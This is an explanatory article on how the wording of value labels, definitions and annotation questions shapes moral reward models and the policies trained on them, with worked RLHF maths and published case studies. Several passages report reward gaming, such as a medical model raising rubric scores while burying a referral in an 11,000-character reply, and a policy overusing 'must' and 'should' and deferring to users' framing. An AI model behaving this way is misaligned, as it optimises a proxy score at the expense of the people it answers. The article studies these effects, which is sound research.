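# How the wording of value labels and definitions affects reward models trained on moral judgements

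## What is a reward model built from moral annotations, and where does wording enter?

A reward model gives a text a numerical score, which developers use as the training signal for another model. The model being trained is called the policy, which means a language model treated as a rule for producing responses to prompts. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can write down. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

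A moral reward model learns from human judgements to score how well a text fits a value such as care or fairness, whereas most reward models score general quality. Wording enters because the people who make these judgements (the annotators) need to be told what to look for. The value label is the short name, such as "care". The value definition is the sentence or paragraph that explains what the label covers. The annotation instructions are everything annotators read, including the definitions, any examples, the question and the answer options.

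### From one chatbot reply to a care score

An example comes from Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, a collection of chatbot replies with moral annotations. A user asks a chatbot whether it ever smokes marijuana illegally. The chatbot answers that it smokes to relax and that this helps its anxiety. Each annotator writes a "rule of thumb" about the reply, a one-sentence judgement of right and wrong, and then answers questions about that rule. Does the reply agree with it? Which moral foundations (basic moral concerns such as care or authority) does it involve? Ziems and colleagues list four rules that could apply:

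| Rule of thumb, in short | Does the reply agree with it? | Foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Using harmful substances is bad | No | Care |
| Trying recreational drugs is okay | Yes | Liberty |
| Breaking the law is wrong | No | Authority |
| People should have access to any treatment that works | Yes | Care, liberty |

Two of these rules concern care. The marijuana reply agrees with one and conflicts with the other, and neither rule rests on a misreading of the reply. The annotators also attach the label "care" to their own rule, not to the reply, so the data don't directly show whether the reply is caring. A developer who wants a care score has to derive one. An obvious way is to take every rule labelled "care" and count the reply as good if it agrees with the rule and bad if it doesn't. The marijuana reply would then enter the training data once as good and once as bad.

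In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024) at IBM describe building reward models for five values from crowd workers' judgements of everyday actions. The judgements came from *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020). For the situation of punching someone, a worker might write that injuring a person is unacceptable. The worker then assigns a moral foundation to that rule, picks out the action in it (injuring a person) and rates the action on a scale from −2 to 2. Dognin and colleagues reduced the ratings to two classes, 0 for negative and 1 for everything else, and trained one classifier per value. They then used the classifiers to score chatbot replies, although the crowd workers had rated everyday actions.

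### Two training targets

A reward model normally starts from a pretrained language model, called the base model. Developers add a small layer that turns the model's final internal representation of a text into a single number. The meaning of that number depends on the training target.

With a classifier, each example is a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a label $z$, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad. The raw number $s_\theta(x,y)$ passes through the sigmoid function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

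$$p_\theta(x,y)=\sigma(s_\theta(x,y)), \qquad \mathcal{L}=-\left[z\log p_\theta+(1-z)\log(1-p_\theta)\right]$$

Lambert gives this loss, binary cross-entropy, for models that learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The moral version replaces "correct" with "good under care". Dognin and colleagues use $p_\theta$, the probability that the response belongs to the good class, directly as the reward.

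The other target uses comparisons. In the standard set-up, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) summarises, an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the preferred one. The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two scores into a probability of preference. Writing $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\sigma\left(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\right)$$

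If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the scores towards the annotator's ranking.

In the Bradley-Terry model, only the gaps between scores matter. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the model's predictions, so a score of 1.3 has no meaning on its own. A classifier's output does have a fixed reference point, which depends on which answers the developer counts as "good". Disagreement about a word also affects the scores. If 60% of annotators call response A the more caring of two, the gap that best fits their answers is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of A. If rephrasing the question lowers that share to 40%, the gap becomes 0.41 in favour of B. The model has no separate term for annotators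 who understood "care" differently, so their disagreement can't be distinguished from noise.

### From scores to behaviour

During training the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy can drift into text that scores well and is useless. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters. Most implementations therefore include a KL penalty, a term that keeps the policy $\pi$ close to the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

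$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers estimate it from the policy's own responses, as the average of $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

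This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. Call it the ideal policy, $\pi_\star$. For any two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, it fixes how much likelier the first is than the second:

$$\frac{\pi_\star(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\; e^{\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)/\beta}$$

The fraction on the right is how strongly the starting model already favours one reply over the other, and the exponential is the effect of the reward. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula gives a fair idea of how much a change of wording could matter. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give the marijuana reply above and a reply that suggests seeing a doctor about the anxiety, and that a care reward model scores them 0.6 and 0.9. With $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy favours the doctor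 reply by a factor of $e^{3}$, about 20. If a reworded definition leads to a reward model whose gap is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the factor falls to about 2.7. With $\beta=1$, the same rewording only lowers it from 1.35 to 1.11. If the rewording lowers every score by the same amount, the gaps and the ideal policy don't change, so a shift in average scores need not mean a shift in behaviour.

### One reward for everything, or one for each value

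In ordinary RLHF, annotators pick the better response overall, and their choices are used to train a single reward score. Nobody has to name a value, and whatever weight annotators give to kindness, honesty or good grammar is mixed into that score.

The alternative is to have one reward per value and a rule for combining them. Dognin and colleagues use a weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i r_i$, where the weights can come from a profile of the user's moral priorities. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement from earlier work, in which the values are ranked and the agent maximises the reward for the highest one before turning to the next. The paper also points out that most work on value alignment by reinforcement learning uses neither approach, and instead has the agent pursue a non-moral reward with ethics as a constraint.

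With a separate reward for each value, developers can see and adjust the balance between values. The labels also matter more, because they have to settle which judgements each reward covers. The rule about access to treatment falls under both care and liberty, so a weighted sum of the rewards can count the same judgement twice.

### Where the labels come from

Many moral datasets take their labels from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) summarises the theory as the view that moral intuitions rest on a few innate concerns, which each culture develops in its own way. The original five are care (against harm), fairness (against cheating), loyalty (against betrayal), authority (against subversion) and sanctity (against degradation).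 Liberty (against oppression) was added later. The theory describes what people moralise about, not what is right.

The other common source is the theory of basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. It has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Each stands for a broad goal in life. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible goals side by side and conflicting goals opposite. Several, such as achievement and hedonism, are not moral values in the everyday sense.

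### Five places where words enter

Wording can affect a reward model's scores through the choice, names and definitions of the values, the annotation question and its answer options, the rule that turns annotations into a reward, and any text the model reads when scoring.

The first choice is which list of values to use, and it is easy to overlook. The marijuana reply drew two rules about liberty, but Dognin and colleagues trained rewards only for the original five foundations, so none of their rewards covers a judgement that rests on liberty alone. A project that used Schwartz's list would have no value called "care". That list puts concern for people close to oneself under benevolence and concern for everyone else under universalism, which also includes equality and social justice.

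A definition then has to settle cases that the name leaves open, and published definitions of the same label differ. The verdict on the marijuana reply, for example, depends on whether care covers harm that people risk doing to themselves. Even an exact definition works only to the extent that annotators apply it. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), driving agents were supposed to follow utilitarianism, the theory that judges acts by their outcomes, but the human raters rewarded what looked heroic to them, and the agents became self-sacrificing. Accuracy recovered once the human feedback was gone, which supports the paper's interpretation that the feedback was the cause. These agents were not language models, but the mechanism does not depend on driving, because a reward model fits the judgements people gave, whatever theory the instructions named.

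A question's wording can make it measure something other than the intended value. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) gave language models moral test items as claims to mark true or false. One item on utilitarianism begins with the question of which of two statements is more useful, but the claim to be marked is that the first is more *pleasant*. Both statements describe an afternoon of hide-and-seek with a younger brother. In one he giggles whenever he is caught, and in the other he gets tired enough to nap without whining. A reader could easily find the giggling more pleasant and the nap more useful. A human annotator would face the same ambiguity as the language model.

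Developers have to convert annotators' answers into numbers. Dognin and colleagues count both neutral and positive judgements as 1. Their reward for care is therefore closer to "nobody would object to this on grounds of care" than to "this is caring", so a bland reply about train times could score well. Ratings on a scale lose information when developers reduce them to pairs of chosen and rejected responses, because a 5 against a 2 then counts the same as a 5 against a 4. The team behind the Llama 2 language model kept the size of the gap in its loss function, but Lambert notes that the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains.

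The last place wording can enter is the input at scoring time. A standard classifier or Bradley-Terry model receives only the prompt and the response. The word "care" may appear only in the file name, and changing it after training has no effect. An AI judge, by contrast, is a language model that developers prompt with a written criterion and ask to score or compare responses. Lambert reprints a widely used judging prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. A moral version would name care and define it, and the definition would be part of the input each time the judge scored a response. The same edit can therefore affect scores by influencing people before training or by changing the model's input during scoring.

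### Unwanted sensitivity and responsiveness

Definitions are meant to affect how annotators label, so only some effects of wording are faults. Unwanted sensitivity is a change in labels, scores or behaviour when the wording changes but the meaning does not. For example, the annotations, rewards and policy should be the same, apart from ordinary noise, whether the instructions define care as "protecting others from harm" or "keeping other people safe from harm".

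Responsiveness is the change in score that should follow when a new wording changes a definition's meaning. Suppose the definition of fairness changes from equal shares to shares by merit. Three friends run a market stall, one of them does most of the work, and a chatbot advises them to split the takings evenly. That advice is fair under the first definition and doubtful under the second, so its score should fall. Advice to one friend to pocket the money while the others are away should score badly under both. A reward model that ignored its definition would show no unwanted sensitivity to wording, but it would be useless to anyone who wanted to change what it rewards by rewriting the definition.

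The length of an edit is a poor guide to the kind of change to expect. Alizadeh and colleagues tested models on statements that a given group *has* some right, such as equal pay, and on versions saying that the group *should have* it. The models affirmed the right more often in the "should" version, which Alizadeh and colleagues take as a sign that the models have learned human aspirations against bias. A plainer explanation for at least part of the gap is that the "has" version can be read as a factual claim, which is false in many places. Adding "should" turned a description into an ideal, so a model that answered both versions identically would have missed the difference.

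## How does a reward model for one value change what a language model does?

Training a policy with a reward model for care makes it produce replies with high care scores more often. How much more often, and whether those replies are actually more caring, are separate questions. Dognin and colleagues built a useful early example in 2024, training a separate policy for each value and publishing a score for each one. Their language model is weak by current standards, but a newer project could follow much the same steps.

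### Five values, five policies

Dognin and colleagues started with Open Assistant 12B, a chat model with 12 billion parameters, and trained five copies, each to score highly on the classifier for one value. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can shift the model. They then tested each trained model on 5,000 unseen questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus, the source of the marijuana example, and averaged the classifier's score over its answers.

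| Value | Starting model | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 91.58% | 98.83% | 7.25 |
| Fairness | 85.20% | 92.40% | 7.20 |
| Sanctity | 78.37% | 93.05% | 14.68 |
| Care | 74.70% | 96.74% | 22.04 |
| Loyalty | 74.38% | 98.20% | 23.82 |

These percentages are average probabilities from the classifiers, so 96.74% doesn't mean that people found 97 replies in 100 caring. Counting neutral judgements as 1 probably contributed to the high starting scores, which limit how much training can add. The authority score, for example, could rise by only about 8 points, and it rose by 7.

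All five scores rose, so PPO found replies that the classifiers scored higher. The table can't show that the replies improved, because the classifiers used to train the policies also scored the replies. If the care classifier gave a high score to any reply that mentions feelings, the care policy would learn to mention feelings, and the table could look the same.

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used a moral classifier to steer agents through 25 text adventure games, but graded the agents against independent annotations that a team of students had spent six months adding to the games' source code. By these annotations, the agents behaved less immorally than before and made about as much progress in the games. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to have a new group of annotators rate replies from before and after training.

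The table also leaves out how each policy scored on the other four values. If the care policy's scores rose just as much on loyalty and fairness, all five classifiers may have learned something like general approval, or even politeness. Scoring every policy with every classifier would have given 25 numbers instead of five and shown whether each policy improved mainly on its own value.

The last stage of the system combines the five policies. Dognin and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the 12B model to reproduce the corpus's reference answer, given the question, the five policies' answers and the user's profile. They did this instead of training one policy on the weighted sum of rewards. They then scored the output with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference.

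The combined system got the highest ROUGE scores, but it was the only one trained on the corpus's answers, so it may just have learned their phrasing. When a Llama 2 model instead combined the five policies' answers from its prompt, it scored lowest. The table is therefore the only direct evidence of what the value rewards did.

### What the "care" classifier learned

The classifiers learned to predict the crowd workers' approval, not the foundation label. Dognin and colleagues don't say how they chose the training examples for each value, but presumably they trained the care classifier on the actions whose rules workers had filed under care. If so, the word "care" determined which actions the classifier was trained on, and the workers' ratings determined what it learned about them.

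On that reading, a change of wording could affect a project like this in two different ways. If the annotation form said "kindness" instead of "care", workers would file somewhat different rules under that label. The classifier would then learn from different actions, although each action would keep its rating. If the question were whether an action is admirable rather than acceptable, the actions would stay the same but many of the 1s would become 0s. The choice of label could also matter very little, because two labels that collect similar examples will produce similar rewards. For example, injuring a friend is bad whether someone files it under care or loyalty.

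Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026) describe the filter explicitly in *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, a follow-up with a co-author from the IBM team. They split the Moral Integrity Corpus into five subsets by value label and trained the same 12B model separately on each. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The five runs used the same settings, so apart from chance, any difference between the care policy and the loyalty policy comes from which examples carried which label. Many examples carry more than one label, which presumably makes the policies more alike.

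Wu and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which of the five value labels an answer carries. A high care score from this classifier means that a statement is *about* care, whereas in the 2024 system it means that annotators would probably not object to the statement. "It's fine to ignore a crying child" is about care, but most annotators would object to it. Wu and colleagues used the scores to select statements for a final answer, not to train a policy. A developer who reused the classifier as a reward might well get a policy that often talks about care.

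### From a reworded definition to a different reply

The previous section gave the ideal policy under a KL penalty as a ratio between two replies. In full, it is

$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\;e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

Each reply's probability after training is its probability before training, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

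Suppose someone asks how to respond to a grieving colleague who wants comments on a weak presentation. The starting model advises waiting a week half the time and being frank now the other half. Under one wording of the care instructions, the reward model scores waiting 0.1 higher than being frank, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\beta=0.05$, the odds in favour of waiting are $e^{0.1/0.05}=e^2$, about 7.4 to 1, so the ideal policy recommends waiting 88% of the time. Under another wording, waiting scores 0.1 lower than being frank, and the ideal policy recommends it 12% of the time.

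The formula doesn't depend on why the gap changed, so responsiveness and unwanted sensitivity can change the policy by the same amount. The effect does depend on the starting model. If it had favoured waiting by 20 to 1, the same rewording would have lowered the share for waiting only from 99% to 73%.

The scale of the reward matters as much as $\beta$. The earlier Bradley-Terry gap of 0.41 reflects a 60% majority of annotators. If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply, then with $\beta=1$ the ideal policy gives the majority's choice 60% of the time, matching the annotators. With $\beta=0.05$ it gives that reply 99.97% of the time. If a rewording then lowers the annotators' support for the reply to 40%, the policy gives it only 0.03% of the time. A small $\beta$ can therefore turn a mild disagreement about what "care" means into near-uniform behaviour, in whichever direction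 the wording tipped the majority.

A constant added to the score of every response to a prompt still cancels, because it multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor. The constant can differ between prompts.

When the reward is a classifier's probability, adding the same amount to every raw score can change the gaps between rewards, because the sigmoid flattens out near 0 and 1. Take two replies with raw scores of 0 and 1, which become probabilities of 0.50 and 0.73. If more generous instructions add 2 to both raw scores, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.95, and the gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.07. At $\beta=0.05$, if the two replies start out equally likely, training makes the better-scoring one about 4 times as likely as the other, instead of about 100 times. Training on a definition so generous that nearly every reply passes therefore does little to make better-scoring replies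 more likely.

Dognin and colleagues mention a KL penalty as an option but don't report whether they used one or how strong it was. We therefore can't tell from their results how far a reworded label would have moved their policies.

### Adding several values together

When a developer adds value rewards together, a rewording can also change how much each value counts. For two replies $A$ and $B$, the gap in total reward is

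$$R(x,A)-R(x,B)=\sum_i w_i\left[r_i(x,A)-r_i(x,B)\right]$$

A value's influence on the choice therefore depends on its weight *and* on how widely its scores spread.

In the grieving colleague example, the care reward is 0.4 higher for waiting, and the fairness reward is 0.1 higher for frankness, because everyone else got their comments straight away. If each value has a weight of 0.5, waiting leads by 0.15 overall. With $\beta=0.05$ and a starting model that favours neither reply, the ideal policy recommends waiting 95% of the time. If a vaguer care question makes annotators disagree more and the care gap falls to 0.05, frankness leads by 0.025. The policy then recommends waiting only 38% of the time, even though the weights and each value's ranking of the replies are unchanged.

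Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The usual procedure, which *DVAO* (2026) sets out, adds the different rewards together before this step, so the division does not correct for differences in their spread. Rewards with high variance then dominate the sum, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

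If four replies have care scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and fairness scores of 0.56, 0.54, 0.52 and 0.50, the two values rank the replies in opposite orders. Their equally weighted sum still ranks the replies as care does, because the care scores are spread ten times as widely. *MO-GRPO* (2025) normalises each reward before combining them, which would make the two values cancel out exactly in this example. But normalising each reward separately can also inflate trivial differences. If four replies about train times differ in care by a thousandth of a point, that difference counts as much as one between kindness and cruelty.

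Combining reward models by vote removes some effects of score scale. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a jury of reward models that rank candidate replies and vote on them. Each juror has its own weights on six moral foundations. Multiplying all of one juror's scores by ten doesn't change its ranking, so its vote stays the same. But each juror still uses a weighted sum of the foundations, and a foundation with widely spread scores can dominate that sum. Freedman used simulated annotators and let the jury pick a reply instead of training a policy. With a jury that mixed simulated values from three centuries, the winning reply depended on the voting rule for two questions out of three.

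### Who makes the moral judgements in later systems?

Few of the later systems described here take their moral reward directly from people. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) infers reward models for different contexts directly from people's judgements of 300 ambiguous scenarios. The options were blame, neutral and support, so the judgements separate the neutral and positive answers that the IBM team merged. Wu and colleagues' policies also rely on human annotations and human-revised answers.

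In some studies, language models supply much of the moral signal used in training. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to choose and reason according to a given ethical theory, using 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4, rather than human annotators, decided which action fit which theory, following instructions and examples for each theory. The trained model's alignment score measures fit with one theory relative to the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. On unseen dilemmas, the score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and by 0.450 for deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules.

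Claude's labels also defined the right answers for the unseen dilemmas, so the gains show that the policy learned Claude's version of each theory under those instructions. If the prompts listed the actions in their numbered order, part of the gain could come from always picking action 1, which was the deontological choice in 74.7% of the evaluation dilemmas. The utilitarian labels were more evenly split, at 58.5%, yet the utilitarian gain was larger, so this shortcut can't explain all of the improvement.

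Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, rewarded models for moral reasoning as scored by an AI judge. Singh did not check the judge against human moral judgements. A 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a standard ethics test fell from 78.0% to 66.5%. The judge may not have caused the drop, since accuracy fell just as far when the reward depended on the model's actions instead, and a 9-billion-parameter model improved slightly.

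In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind had a model argue dilemmas from classic novels under five ethical theories and then judge its own arguments in pairs. When the judge picked the same argument in both orders of presentation, it agreed with human ratings of argument quality on 78.5% of pairs. After training, the policy changed its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas in 6.6% of cases when the options were swapped, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy on the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted users' framing of a situation more often.

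The judge rewarded words such as "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style, and the policy used many more of them. Of the style features, 86% moved in the same direction whichever of the five ethical theories the prompt named. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained each version only once, and they rewarded good argument rather than a value such as care. Still, their results suggest that the question put to the judge can shape a policy's style more than the value's name in the prompt.

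### Higher scores, worse answers

A model trained to score higher on a reward can get worse at what the reward is meant to measure, as the medical study *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows. Its reward comes from a rubric, a checklist of written criteria for each question. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on this reward raised its score on criteria of the same kind from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on criteria written by practising clinicians, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same AI judge produced both scores, so a difference between judges can't explain the contrast, but the second score isn't a verdict from physicians.

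The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires a referral that isn't buried in text. This happened largely because the reward is a sum in which each criterion adds a fixed amount, however hard it is to meet, so a reminder to drink water can add as much as the right decision about going to hospital. In edits to the untrained model's answers, naming an extra item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

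The study then kept the criteria word for word and changed other parts of the training:

| Training reward | Rubric coverage | Clinicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

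Exact wording therefore isn't enough to fix what a reward teaches. With identical criteria, the rule for combining them moved the clinicians' score by 9 to 11 points, and shorter answers barely helped. A KL penalty with $\beta=0.04$ restored much of the score, but only because the policy had then learned almost nothing. (That value isn't comparable with the 0.05 in the example above, because GRPO rescales the rewards first.)

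Adding up moral scores allows the same trade-offs as adding up rubric scores. If a developer sums scores for care, loyalty and authority, a reply can make up for a cruel remark by being loyal and respectful. The size of the damage may differ, because a classifier trained on approval has no checklist of items for a reply to mention, although it may well reward caring vocabulary. Even with rubrics, the result depended on the subject. In the study, training models on writing tasks with the same kind of sum raised the score on held-out criteria by 16 points.

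## What do names such as care and fairness leave open until they are defined?

Moral foundations theory doesn't settle exactly which judgements belong under each of its labels. When Ziems and colleagues prepared the Moral Integrity Corpus, they found no single definition of any foundation in the theory's main texts, so they wrote working definitions from longer discussions. Forbes and colleagues had already written different ones for *Social Chemistry 101*. As a result, Dognin and colleagues' care classifier and Wu and colleagues' care policy, which came later, are based on different definitions of care.

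### The same label in two annotation projects

The table shortens both sets of definitions. The last column gives a rule that fits one definition much better than the other.

| Label | Forbes and colleagues | Ziems and colleagues | Test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Preventing or inflicting pain or suffering | Wanting someone to be "safe, healthy, and happy" | Throw your friend a birthday party |
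| Fairness | "Equity, justice, and rights" | Wanting people treated "equally or equitably" | Don't stop people from voting |
| Loyalty | Obligations to group, family and nation | Wanting unity and kept promises; lying counts as betrayal | Lying is wrong |
| Authority | Deference to tradition or legitimate authority | Respect for roles, duties, privacy, peace and order | Don't share medical information without permission |
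| Sanctity | Abhorrence of disgusting things; purity | Wanting things clean and pure; selfish desires count as degradation | Don't be greedy |
| Liberty | Left out | Wanting people free to make their own decisions | Don't stop people from voting |

The party and greed rules are invented. The other three come from the instructions and qualifying test for the Moral Integrity Corpus, where Ziems and colleagues put voting under liberty, lying under loyalty and medical privacy under authority. Under Forbes and colleagues' definitions, voting would fit best under fairness, which covers rights. Lying to a stranger breaks no obligation to a group, and passing on a medical record need not defy any authority. A reward model for authority could therefore penalise gossip about a neighbour's illness if it were trained on the Moral Integrity Corpus, but ignore the gossip if it were trained on Forbes and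 colleagues' corpus.

Examples can broaden a definition. Ziems and colleagues illustrate fairness with rules against stealing and against leaving utility bills unpaid, and neither is an obvious case of unequal treatment. They list "You shouldn't do drugs" under sanctity, but in the marijuana example they connect the rule against harmful substances with care. This isn't a contradiction, since annotators could choose several labels, but an annotator who followed the sanctity example closely might not label the drug rule as care. Forbes and colleagues kept adding clarifications and examples to their instructions during the project, so later workers had fuller guidance than earlier ones.

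The questionnaire in *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing* measures liberty with two scales. One concerns economic and government liberty, such as the right of successful businesspeople to enjoy their wealth, and the other concerns freedom to live as one chooses. Ziems and colleagues' definition of liberty could cover both, but their examples are about control over one's body, voting and religion. Annotators must decide for themselves whether a rule against taxing the rich belongs under liberty.

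### Fairness as equality or as merit

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure how much weight people give each foundation, also left the meaning of fairness open. *The Moral Foundations of Vaccine Passports* reproduces two of its fairness items. In one, respondents rate how relevant it is to a moral decision whether someone "acted unfairly", and they decide for themselves what "unfairly" means. In the other, they judge whether it is wrong that rich children inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing, which is about unequal shares.

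According to the encyclopedia entry *Moral foundations theory*, Jonathan Haidt added liberty to the theory after economic conservatives complained that it had missed their idea of fairness as getting what one has earned. Fairness then came to mean mainly proportionality. Ziems and colleagues adopted liberty as a foundation but still defined fairness as equal or equitable treatment.

The revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, replaces fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions* summarises equality as covering equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality as covering rewards and punishments that match what people deserve. *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023), which introduced the questionnaire, used data from 25 populations and found the two to be distinct. In *All Things Being Equal* (2019), Skurka, Jarman-Miller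 and colleagues tested "proportionality" and "equity" on a national sample of US adults, split at random into two halves of 1,499. They found that both were distinct from the original foundations and that equity helped to predict people's political leaning.

"Equity" is a risky word to put in a definition of fairness because researchers use it in different senses. Skurka and colleagues contrast it with proportionality, but Equity/Undeservingness, one of the extra foundations that Ziems and colleagues considered and left out, connects it with what people deserve. Forbes and colleagues use "equity" in their definition of fairness and Ziems and colleagues use "equitably", so an annotator could read either definition in either sense.

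This affects training labels. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot how to share a €1,000 bonus between two employees. Mira did nearly all the work, and Tom spent the project on his phone. The chatbot recommends €500 each. The table gives the fairness label for that reply, where 1 means good and 0 means bad.

| Definition in the instructions | Verdict on the equal split | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Equality, from the MFQ-2 | Fair, because the shares are equal | 1 |
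| Proportionality, from the MFQ-2 | Unfair, because Tom didn't earn his share | 0 |
| "Equally or equitably" (Ziems and colleagues) | Fair by "equally", unclear by "equitably" | Probably 1 |
| "Equity, justice, and rights" (Forbes and colleagues) | Depends on what the annotator thinks is just | 0 or 1 |

Suppose 60% of annotators who work from the last definition approve of the equal split. A classifier that fits their answers perfectly gives the reply a score of 0.6. Separate rewards would score it near 1 for equality and near 0 for proportionality, and a developer who weighted them 0.6 and 0.4 would get about the same total. But the developer would have chosen those weights, whereas the weights in the single reward depend on who happened to do the annotating.

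The choice of annotators probably affects how an undefined value name is interpreted. Only a quarter of the workers on the Moral Integrity Corpus leaned conservative. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* reports that progressives give particular priority to care and equality, while people on both sides value proportionality. If fairness is left undefined, a mostly liberal group might therefore interpret it as equal shares more often than the general public would.

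Freedman's jury of reward models, described earlier, treats equality and proportionality as separate dimensions. Three of the six simulated groups have average weights with opposite signs on the two. Sixteenth-century traditionalists, for example, have weights of −1.0 for equality and 0.8 for proportionality, while twenty-first-century progressives have 1.2 and 0.2. If a reply gains one point on equality and loses one on proportionality, its score falls by 1.8 with the traditionalists and rises by 1.0 with the progressives. Freedman set these weights by hand, so they illustrate differences that a single fairness score would hide, but they don't measure how often real people differ in this way.

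### How consistently do people apply the labels?

Workers on the Moral Integrity Corpus had to get at least six of seven questions right on a qualifying test. Six questions asked which moral foundation best fits a rule, so the test favoured people who read the labels as Ziems and colleagues did. Those who passed entered a trial round, in which one of the researchers checked every answer and gave feedback until the worker had completed four tasks in a row correctly. In the main round, the checks covered only the written rules, not the labels. The 186 annotators who took part could give a rule several foundations or none.

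To measure agreement, Ziems and colleagues asked three new annotators to label each rule without seeing the conversation it came from. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the answers that comes from the rules rather than the annotators, ranged from 0.42 to 0.72. The range covers four kinds of question: whether the reply agrees with the rule, how many people would accept the rule, how serious it is to break it, and which moral foundations it involves. It therefore doesn't measure agreement about care or fairness alone.

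Ziems and colleagues also report how well people and a classifier predict each foundation. The classifier is ALBERT, a small language model they trained on the corpus. They measure performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that are found.

| Foundation | Human F1 | Classifier F1 |
|---|---|---|
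| Care | 57.3 | 75.3 |
| Loyalty | 48.2 | 62.7 |
| Authority | 37.8 | 54.3 |
| Fairness | 35.1 | 59.6 |
| Liberty | 32.1 | 58.0 |
| Sanctity | 30.8 | 40.8 |

A classifier can beat people at predicting human labels without understanding the values any better than they do, because it can learn the most common reading of each label. Ziems and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the human scores, but they probably compared one person's labels with another's. If 70% of annotators file a rule under loyalty and the other 30% under fairness, a classifier that always answers "loyalty" matches a random annotator 70% of the time. Two random annotators match each other only 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$), because each brings a personal reading of the labels.

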